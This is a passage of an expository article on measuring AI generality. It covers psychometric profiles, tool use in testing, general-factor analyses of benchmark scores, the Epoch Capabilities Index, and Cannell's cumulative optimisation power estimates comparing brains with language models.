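A short test can indicate much about a person's other abilities. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards can probably also follow a complicated argument, because the two abilities tend to go together in people. A machine might repeat a million digits and still fail to follow the argument. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests may not measure the same thing in a computer, and that researchers should check each one before using it.

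Some of the categories fit AI systems awkwardly. People read with their eyes, but a language model receives text directly, in chunks that are often whole words, so it can understand a long report but have trouble spelling. Burnell and colleagues add text perception to their list as an ability with no direct human equivalent, and require only that an AGI understand a text as well as a person reading it on a page would. Other machine abilities, such as sensing distance with lasers, are not on the list yet.

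GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for speed in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, although it writes far faster than any typist. It lost marks on tasks like drawing circles with a mouse and reacting to a colour. These tasks make sense for people, because people's quick reactions go with other mental abilities. But a machine's result depends partly on its hardware and network connection, so Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately and leave it out of their ten faculties.

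The comparison is still useful despite these problems. If people can do something and a system can't, the system is not as general as people, however psychologists categorise abilities. Passing the tests is weaker evidence, because it supports a broad conclusion only if systems that pass also do well on other tasks, and researchers have to establish that separately for machines.

### Do tools count?

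GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage also depends on what counts as part of the system. One test item requires recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A model by itself cannot do this, but a model with a file of saved notes can look up the list.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat such aids mainly as "capability contortions", their term for using one strength to hide a weakness. For example, developers can feed a model a huge amount of text at once to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or connect it to a search engine to make up for facts it can't reliably recall. The researchers argue that these workarounds are inefficient and create a brittle illusion of generality. Reynolds also asks whether an aid extends an ability or merely replaces a missing one, and would test this by taking the aid away.

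Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Testing the model alone also would not show what users will get. But when the whole system is tested, a model seems more intelligent if it has better software around it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. For example, questions about history don't test a system's memory if it can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding case by case whether to allow tools, and giving human participants the same ones.

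Whether to test an AI system with tools such as notes and a search engine depends on what the result is for. An employer who wants to know whether the system can do a job should test it with these tools, since human staff have them too. A researcher who wants to know why it fails should also test it without them. A file of notes can hold a grocery list, but it helps much less with a skill that takes practice, such as playing the violin. Testing the system both ways shows how much of its generality comes from the tools.

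### From profiles to work

Neither group of researchers claims that its framework predicts which jobs AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for work, so a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. ADeLe successfully predicted answers to unfamiliar test questions, which shows that a profile of abilities can be informative, but most jobs are less clearly defined than test questions.

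One difference between tests and jobs is how easily someone can check the result. A task is verifiable if its result can be checked reliably. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether each step of a formal proof is valid, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. An open-ended task, such as deciding which product a company should develop, has no such check, and people may disagree about the answer for years.

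The ten-ability profile can easily fail to show that a system is better at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones, because the same ability can involve both. Planning a trip around fixed flight times and planning a career both involve planning, but only the first has an answer that an examiner can mark. Tests mostly use verifiable tasks because they are easier to score. A system's profile could therefore improve every year while its performance on open-ended work improves much more slowly. Morris and colleagues wanted to include open-ended tasks that need human judges because they expected such tasks to resemble real work more closely.

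Even a test that included them would leave out much of what determines how AI affects work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI transforms society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI capabilities. A hospital may need new procedures, training and insurance before it uses a system that is already good enough. For decisions about a particular use, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system on the actual work from start to finish. The profile can then help explain a failure, for example by showing that the system loses track of a patient's history because its memory is poor, not because it lacks medical knowledge.

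## Do AI systems have one general ability or several?

A profile of ten abilities is more useful than a single number only if the abilities can vary separately. If every model that did better at mathematics also did better by a matching amount at reading, planning and everything else, we could test one ability and work out the rest.

Human intelligence falls somewhere between one general ability and several separate ones. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). AI models' scores correlate even more strongly.

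### Extracting a general factor

To look for a general factor, researchers put test scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, which is called the first principal component. If all the weights are positive, so that a better score on any test raises the sum, researchers treat it as a general factor.

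The more strongly the tests correlate, the more of the total variance this component accounts for. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, its share is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 1.4) ÷ 3, or 80 per cent, of the variance. It would account for 33 per cent even if the tests were unrelated, because the variance is divided among only three components. With twelve unrelated tests the figure is 8 per cent, so a large share is weaker evidence of a general ability when it comes from only a few tests.

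Many researchers use factor analysis instead. It excludes variation unique to one test, such as the effect of an oddly worded question, and usually gives a lower figure for the same scores.

The size of a general factor says nothing about how general any one model is. Consider two imaginary groups of three models.

| Group | Model | Maths | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 50 | 30 | 5 |
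| First | B | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| First | C | 90 | 70 | 15 |
| Second | D | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| Second | E | 79 | 80 | 81 |
| Second | F | 80 | 81 | 79 |

In the first group, every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, so one factor accounts for all the variation, yet all three models are almost blind. In the second group, every pair has a correlation of −0.5 and there is no general factor, although each model does about equally well at everything. The factor describes how the models in a group differ. To measure how general a single model is, we need something like its agent characteristic curve.

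The factor also depends on which models and tests are in the table. Adding chess programs and a chess test to a table of language models would weaken the factor, even though the language models had not changed.

### One large factor

Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, after removing near-copies from a public collection of 3,862 models. All 66 correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, as in people (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge), but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

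The choice of tests partly explains why the correlations are higher for AI systems than for people. Nine of the twelve tests took their questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Six had more than 500 questions each, which reduces the effect of luck and so raises the correlations. With only the shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.55 to 0.60 between the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test.

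Newer models show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. Overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but results on one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in a picture, correlated at only 0.09. Results on the picture test correlated at 0.87 with those on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though this figure comes from just six models. The general factor therefore poorly predicts performance on at least one kind of task that the standard benchmarks hardly cover.

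Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, we would expect a bigger gap. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and some benchmarks covered models released years apart. Almost any test will rank GPT-2, from 2019, below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, so including models from such different years can raise the correlation between two benchmarks even if they measure separate abilities.

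The factor explains less of the variance when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half the variance in a set that included tasks such as operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. It also reports a second component, just large enough to distinguish from noise. Models that scored high on this component were good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

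### When one factor becomes three

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tests shared, and models with more weights tended to score higher on it.

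Kearns then tried a method in which a model's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its scores. The method also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one, in which raising a score from 90 to 95 per cent takes a larger gain in ability than raising it from 50 to 55. The new method gave three main factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. The S-shaped curve caused the change, since a version with the curve but without size gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The number of abilities researchers find can therefore depend on how they convert scores into ability.

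Model size explains some of the agreement between tests. When Kearns removed its effect from the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the agreement remains unexplained. The three factors are also compatible with a general ability, because the method allows them to correlate with one another.

### Did the general factor weaken?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for changes over time by collecting the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouping the models by period. The results below are for models with scores on MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test.

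| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company was training larger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise, most visibly with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

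The 64 per cent is very weak evidence for this. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because so few scores often correlate by chance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test and treats the figure as a description.

The fall in the middle of 2024 has better support. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions included, the share fell from 92 per cent in the earlier period to 77 per cent in the later one, with seven models in each. Krakauer checked these results by randomly shuffling the scores thousands of times. In both periods, the general factor was larger than chance would produce, and there was no sign of a second factor.

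Krakauer interprets the fall to 77 per cent as a real divergence in how companies built their models. The fall may also have happened because the later models' scores were bunched near the top of the tests, averaging 80 per cent, up from 59. When most models get most questions right, a few errors can decide their ranking, so the correlations can fall even if no company has specialised.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain in one ability at the expense of another. With the factor removed from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But this average isn't evidence of trade-offs, because the calculation would produce almost the same value without them. The factor weights the five benchmarks about equally, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to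 roughly zero. A higher remaining score on one benchmark then has to be offset by lower scores on the others, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

### Why do the scores rise together?

One possible explanation is that later models are better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance on each benchmark. When Krakauer removed a steady trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent for 19 models, and every correlation stayed positive. Time therefore explains only part of the pattern. But companies often release a large model and a small one together, and the large one is usually better at most things. Krakauer's correction doesn't remove that difference. Kearns did correct for size, but that doesn't remove the effect of time.

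Shared training data could also produce a general factor. Companies train their models on much the same internet text, so a model that has learned more from it will do better at law, history and algebra. Companies also prepare extra training material for many kinds of task at once.

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models at the time were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics.

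A strong general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small skills, and a model's level at one is unrelated to its level at any other. Each test draws equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. By the formula above, the first component would account for 63 per cent of the variance across twelve such tests.

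An experiment might settle the matter where more correlations of the same kind won't. Researchers could give a model extra training on one kind of task and measure how much it improves at unrelated ones. It should improve at all of them in the deep world, but only at the task it practised in the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers have not prepared for, to see whether the general factor predicts the results, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Models' general standing barely predicted their scores on the picture patterns used by Haznitrama and colleagues, which is a small piece of evidence for separate abilities.

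### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single number can be a useful summary whatever causes the general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, which matters because researchers stop using a benchmark once most new models score almost perfectly on it.

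The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also applies it to forecasting and to the speed of algorithmic progress. It borrows a formula that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.
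- α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of coloured-grid puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
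| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own level of difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

The index can compare two models with no test in common through a third model that shares a test with each. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, an old model scores 27 per cent and a newer one 73 per cent, which puts them about 10 points below and 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, or about 20 points apart. On the second, the newer model scores 27 per cent and the latest model 50 per cent, which puts the latest model about 10 points above the newer one and so about 30 points above the old one. In practice a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of uncertainty for each. Epoch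 AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula has no term for a model's generality. The slope varies by benchmark, not by model, so two models with the same ECI should get the same score on every benchmark, and a model with a higher ECI should do better on all of them. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, and the ECI averages out their strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Like an average score, the ECI mixes capability with generality.

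### Putting people on the same scale

The assumption of a single ability works fairly well for language models, which are built in similar ways, but it fails when people are included. Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the opposite. Under the ECI formula, whichever has the higher capability must do better on both tests.

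In 2026, an extension of the index replaced the single ability with four and added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Its formula is:

expected score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and each a is how much the benchmark depends on the corresponding ability. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score that guessing would give. Because the formula separates these abilities, a person can be ahead of a model on puzzles and behind it on science.

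The four abilities were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The last may reflect the tests' age more than a separate ability, because hardly anyone has run them on models released since mid-2024. The method predicted withheld scores much better with four abilities than with one. As of August 2026, it placed the best models above every group of people on scientific knowledge but below experts on abstract puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 a month later suggest that the gap on puzzles has narrowed.

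Four is only a rough estimate of the number of abilities. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so many different sets of abilities fitted the data equally well. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs put the groups of people in noticeably different places.

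### Does capability have a unit?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. There is a good case that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability is linear in the way temperature is, where each extra degree is the same increase.

The equal steps in the ECI come from its formula. Suppose we replace every model's ECI with 2^(ECI ÷ 10), so that models at 110, 120 and 130 now score 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. The models stay in the same order, but steady progress becomes repeated doubling. If we also rewrite the formula to convert the new scores back before using them, it will predict exactly the same benchmark results, so we can't use benchmark results to decide which scale is right.

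The ECI is arguably the simpler of the two, because it uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, only shifted along the scale and stretched, while the doubling scale would need a differently shaped curve for each. Physicists had a similar reason to trust thermometers, because many liquids expand at a nearly constant rate as they get hotter. But there is no obvious reason why science exams, puzzles and programming tasks should all follow one curve, and the data are too sparse and noisy to show whether they do.

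Even a perfect scale of performance on benchmark questions would not measure the abilities the questions are supposed to test. A learner who makes three mistakes in a driving test is probably a better driver than one who makes six, but this doesn't mean the first is twice as good.

Some measures have a natural unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete about half the time. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, steady gains on the ECI correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, and a 20-point gain would raise it from one hour to about sixteen.

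The time horizon is measured in hours, but that doesn't make hours a unit of capability. If they were, each doubling of the horizon would be as big an advance as all previous progress in AI. Few people would say that about a new version of a model that doubled the horizon.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast progress appears. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Many of the benchmarks introduced from then on tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of benchmarks.

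None of this matters much when we rank very different models, since GPT-5 will come out ahead of GPT-2 on any sensible scale. The order of two models with similar capabilities is less certain, because a different set of benchmarks might reverse it. There may be no single way to rank a person against a language model. We can't use a scale like the ECI to show that one model is twice as capable as another. We also can't use it to show that capability grew faster this year than last, unless we accept its assumption about the curves.

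This limits how we can test Cannell's measure. Operations have a unit and a true zero, so we can say that one system used ten times as many as another to learn. We can check whether the system that used more is more capable, but not whether it is ten times as capable.

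## What is cumulative optimisation power, and how is it calculated?

Cannell took the phrase "optimisation power" from an older measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. Under that measure, a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits, regardless of the effort that went into it. Calculating the bits requires specifying which outcomes were possible and how likely each was by chance.

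### Compared with what?

Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what "a million random tries" means. The answer can change the score a lot. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it always prints 0. If the printer can handle up to ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ outcomes and the program scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66 bits, although the program is the same and its task is no harder.

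Armstrong also objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI might find a plan that is ten thousand bits more improbable than the best human plan but only slightly better. Bits also don't measure how clever the method was. One reader of Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem with no known method that is always fast. If one guess in a million is right in both cases, a pocket calculator doing the subtraction and a program that could quickly solve any such formula would both score about 20 bits.

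One fix is to replace the count of outcomes with probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) starts from a default distribution, meaning how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A result that had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway then scores 2 bits. This resolves the printer example if everyone agrees on the defaults, but a reader replied that finding them is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should score more bits in the desert, but how many more depends on what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong raised the related difficulty that a world without the agent differs from ours in many ways besides the one we want to measure.

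The 2023 post also includes an attempt to give more credit for outcomes that are much better than the alternatives. The resulting score depends on how bad the worst outcome on the list is, even if that outcome could never happen.

To compare a honey bee with a language model in bits, we would need a list of outcomes, an order of preference and a default distribution for each, and nobody has these. The main attraction of Cannell's measure is that we can count operations without them.

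### Operations times steps

Cannell's formula is:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in one step of learning and T is the number of steps. Cannell hypothesises that the capability of the best systems is roughly proportional to P. Capability has no agreed unit, so "proportional" can't be tested literally. Cannell also describes P as a constraint, which is a weaker claim. If P is only a constraint, a system with a small P can't be very capable, but one with a large P may still be useless.

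The first condition of the hypothesis is that the system can learn well. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) explains this as having an architecture flexible enough to represent many kinds of solution and a learning method that settles on good ones. Deep Blue fails this condition because its programmers supplied most of the knowledge it used.

The second condition is that memory capacity should be roughly in proportion to the data the system learns from. Without it, size and training time would be interchangeable in P. A network with a trillion connections that learns for ten steps has the same P as one with ten connections that learns for a trillion steps, even though the first has trained on very little data and the second can store very little of what it learns.

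Cannell estimates a brain's capacity at about 5 bits per synapse, and a neural network's as the number of weights times the bits used to store each one. A human brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits and receives 10¹⁶ bits of sensory data by the age of 30. For the cat, both figures are about 10¹³. But the honey bee takes in a hundred times as many bits as it can store, and the roundworm *C. elegans* a thousand times as many, so capacity and data are only very roughly in proportion. The figures for machines are similarly loose. VPT, a program that learned to play Minecraft from videos, trained on 2 × 10¹⁵ bits if we count the raw video and about 2 × 10¹² if we allow for compression.

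Even when both conditions hold, systems with the same P can differ. Cannell pointed out in 2023 that the same amount of training compute can produce a brain-sized network that learns from one human lifetime of experience, or a network a hundredth of the size that learns from far more. P would rank the two equally. GPT-4 was the second kind, and in Cannell's judgement it knew far more than any one person but still lacked much of an expert's ability to handle new problems.

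The total covers a single lifetime or training run, so it leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the animal started to learn. Cannell accepts that evolution contributed much more than learning does in the smallest brains, but argues that a genome can hold only about as much information as a tiny brain, so animals with larger brains must learn most of what they know during their own lifetimes. This argument is reasonable for a cat, but much weaker for the bee and weaker still for the roundworm.

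### Why call it power?

Cannell regards training as a search for circuits that solve tasks, and the operations used in training as the total optimisation applied to that search. Computation also uses energy, and Cannell concedes that "total optimisation energy" would be a more accurate name, but kept "power" because the term was better known.

The link with energy comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The amount an animal can eat therefore limits how many operations its brain can perform. If brains already work close to the physical limit, an animal can't get many more operations out of the same food, and natural selection will have strongly favoured brains that use each operation efficiently.

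Whether brains are close to the limit depends on how much energy one operation requires. A human brain runs on roughly 10 watts. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough for about 17 million erasures per synapse every second, while a typical synapse receives about one signal per second. By this measure, the brain is nowhere near the limit. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the bare minimum is the wrong comparison, because a synapse does something like a multiplication using noisy physical quantities, and needs about 100,000 charged particles to match the precision of an 8-bit number. All the brain's synapses together would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and sending signals along the brain's wiring would take up to about another watt. That would put the brain within a factor of ten or so of the physical limit.

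This argument depends mostly on the figure of 100,000 particles. Representing a number in binary takes far fewer particles than representing it by a quantity of charge. Cannell answers that a digital circuit needs many switches and wires to multiply two binary numbers, so it saves little at 8-bit precision. But many synapses are less precise, and Cannell notes that their minimum would be much lower.

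Even if Cannell is right about the physics, the energy argument shows only that operations use a lot of energy. Concluding that the operations are useful also requires that evolution selected against brains that waste them.

Cannell's 2023 *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* instead defines intelligence by the mutual information between the actions an agent could take now and the states of the world it could observe later. Mutual information is how many bits we learn about one thing by finding out another. Suppose an agent can press any of eight buttons with equal probability. The mutual information is 3 bits if each button reliably produces a different result, and zero if they all do the same thing.

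Like Yudkowsky's measure, this one measures results, but it doesn't require an order of preference. Cannell treats computation as a cause of those results, arguing that an agent can have a large, precise influence on the future only if it can predict the effects of its actions, and that learning to predict takes a great deal of computation. The total is therefore limited by the available computation multiplied by the intelligence the software gets from each operation. P alone leaves out the second factor, or assumes it is about the same for all good learners.

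The new definition has its own problem, which is that a toddler in front of the eight buttons has the same 3 bits as an engineer who knows what each one does, because the bits here come from the control panel. Armstrong had noticed that Yudkowsky's measure similarly gives a foolish king more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He did not count this as a fault, because the measure is meant to show how much a system achieves in its own situation, but it is more of a problem in a definition of intelligence.

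### From synapses to totals

For a brain, Cannell takes C to be the number of synapses, as if each performed one operation per step, and assumes 100 steps a second until the animal matures. A honey bee has about a billion synapses and matures in about ten days, or a million seconds:

10⁹ synapses × 100 per second × 10⁶ seconds = 10¹⁷ operations

For the cat and the raven, Cannell starts from the number of neurons and assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron. The calculation is easier for language models because developers know how many weights they trained and on how much text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, has 174.6 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads. Each weight takes about six operations per example, as in the toy network described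 earlier.

| System | C: operations per step | T: steps | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2.2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 1.05 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ |

(Cannell's notes say that GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, but the total that Cannell uses, 3 × 10²³, agrees with Brown and colleagues.)

The raven's total is about nine times the cat's. Its larger number of synapses accounts for less than a factor of two. The rest comes from learning time, which Cannell puts at about three years for the raven and less than eight months for the cat. GPT-3 performs slightly fewer operations per step than the cat, but its total is higher because it takes 150 times as many steps.

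The table counts operations differently for brains and networks. It counts six operations for each of GPT-3's weights but only one for each animal synapse, so counting six for both would raise every animal's total sixfold. Cannell also includes everything an animal's brain does until it matures, whether a bee is learning where the flowers are or just flying home, but includes only training for GPT-3. This is partly justified, because a brain keeps learning while it acts, whereas GPT-3's weights did not change while people were using it. But nobody knows what share of a bee's operations contributes to learning.

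Cannell calculates the figure for part of a brain as a share of the figure for the whole brain. The regions that handle language make up about a tenth of the human brain, so they get a tenth of the human total. Any error in the figure for the whole brain carries over to the parts.

### One brain, several totals

The human brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and Cannell assumes it learns for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Its neurons can fire about 100 times a second but on average fire about once. At the average rate, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so P is roughly 10²³. At the maximum rate, it performs roughly 10¹⁶, so P is roughly 10²⁵, which is the figure Cannell uses.

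The choice of rate determines whether a human or GPT-3 has the larger total. A human has about 30 times GPT-3's total at the maximum rate, but less than GPT-3 at the average rate.

Cannell uses the higher figure because artificial networks do not skip idle connections. When a unit's output is zero, the chip usually multiplies the zero by the weight anyway, and that multiplication counts towards the network's training compute. A brain that updated all its synapses 100 times a second would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, although only about one in a hundred would involve a signal. Counting idle synapses therefore measures the brain in the same way as GPT-3. But it also makes the brain's total depend partly on the inefficiency of current chips, and engineers are designing chips that skip the zeros.

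Joseph Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), counts only the signals that arrive at synapses. Carlsmith considers an average of 100 firings a second per neuron too high and uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because firing a neuron takes so much energy. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, Carlsmith's range gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The low figure of 1 FLOP covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, and the high figure of 100 leaves room for more complicated chemistry.

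| Estimate | Operations per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, average firing rate | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ |
| Cannell, maximum firing rate | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 10²² |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |

Both of Cannell's figures fit within Carlsmith's range, but Carlsmith asked a different question, which was how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Open Philanthropy compares this to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. We might find that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning the minimum, and no number of bricks is equivalent to the steel bridge. Carlsmith puts the chance that the brain's tasks need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10 per cent, so a total above 10³⁰ remains possible.

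Neuroscience can't yet narrow this down much. Scientists had mapped the connections between the roundworm's 302 neurons by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Cannell's total for the worm, 10¹¹, comes from the same multiplication as the others.

If the assumed firing rate is wrong by the same factor for every animal, the animals keep their order but all shift by the same factor relative to the machines. Comparisons between two brains are therefore more reliable than comparisons between a brain and a network, but a forecast of human-level AI depends on comparing brains with networks.

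Operations may also be the wrong thing to count. In 2023 Cannell suggested that GPT-4 fell short of people partly because of memory traffic. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, while a graphics chip must repeatedly fetch weights from memory. By Cannell's estimates, GPT-4's training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as a human lifetime at the maximum rate, so the two would have about the same P. But the training used only 10²² memory operations, 10 to 1,000 times fewer than the 10²³ to 10²⁵ estimated for a person.

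### Fifty thousand trillion trillion operations and nothing learned

The largest total in Cannell's table belongs to the mining network of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had no intelligence. Ethereum relied on mining until September 2022. Computers around the world competed to find numbers that passed a mathematical test, and they could find them only by guessing repeatedly.

Over nearly five years the miners averaged about 3 × 10¹⁴ guesses a second. A good graphics card manages about 10⁸, so this was the work of some 3 million cards. Each could have performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second if it had been training a neural network instead:

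3 × 10⁶ cards × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is 5,000 times Cannell's figure for a human and about a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4. The figure is for what the cards could have done, because mining uses a different kind of arithmetic. Ethereum's score is also quite high in bits. A second of guessing would turn up, on average, a number as rare as one in 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 48 bits. But the last guess was no better than the first, because the miners' computers kept nothing from one attempt that could help with the next.

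Cannell lists Ethereum with zeros for memory capacity and data, so it fails the hypothesis's conditions and is not a counterexample. The hypothesis depends heavily on these conditions, because without them Ethereum, which is effectively a lottery, would rank above every brain on Earth.

We can exclude Ethereum without asking how capable it is, because it has no memory and no data. Whether a system learns efficiently is harder to check. A network trained on random noise can have plenty of memory and data, and we would usually find out that its training had failed by noticing that it can't do anything. Cannell wrote in 2023 that the architecture and algorithms decide whether 10²⁵ FLOP produce "an AGI or a weather simulation or noise", and that the brain's total sets expectations for successful training runs. If "successful" means that the system turned out to be capable, the hypothesis can't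 be falsified, because every disappointing system is excluded from the comparison. To test it, we have to decide which systems qualify before we look at what they can do.

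## Does cumulative optimisation power rank brains and AI systems correctly?

Cannell's 2022 post gives P for 17 brains, brain regions and artificial networks, besides the Ethereum network.

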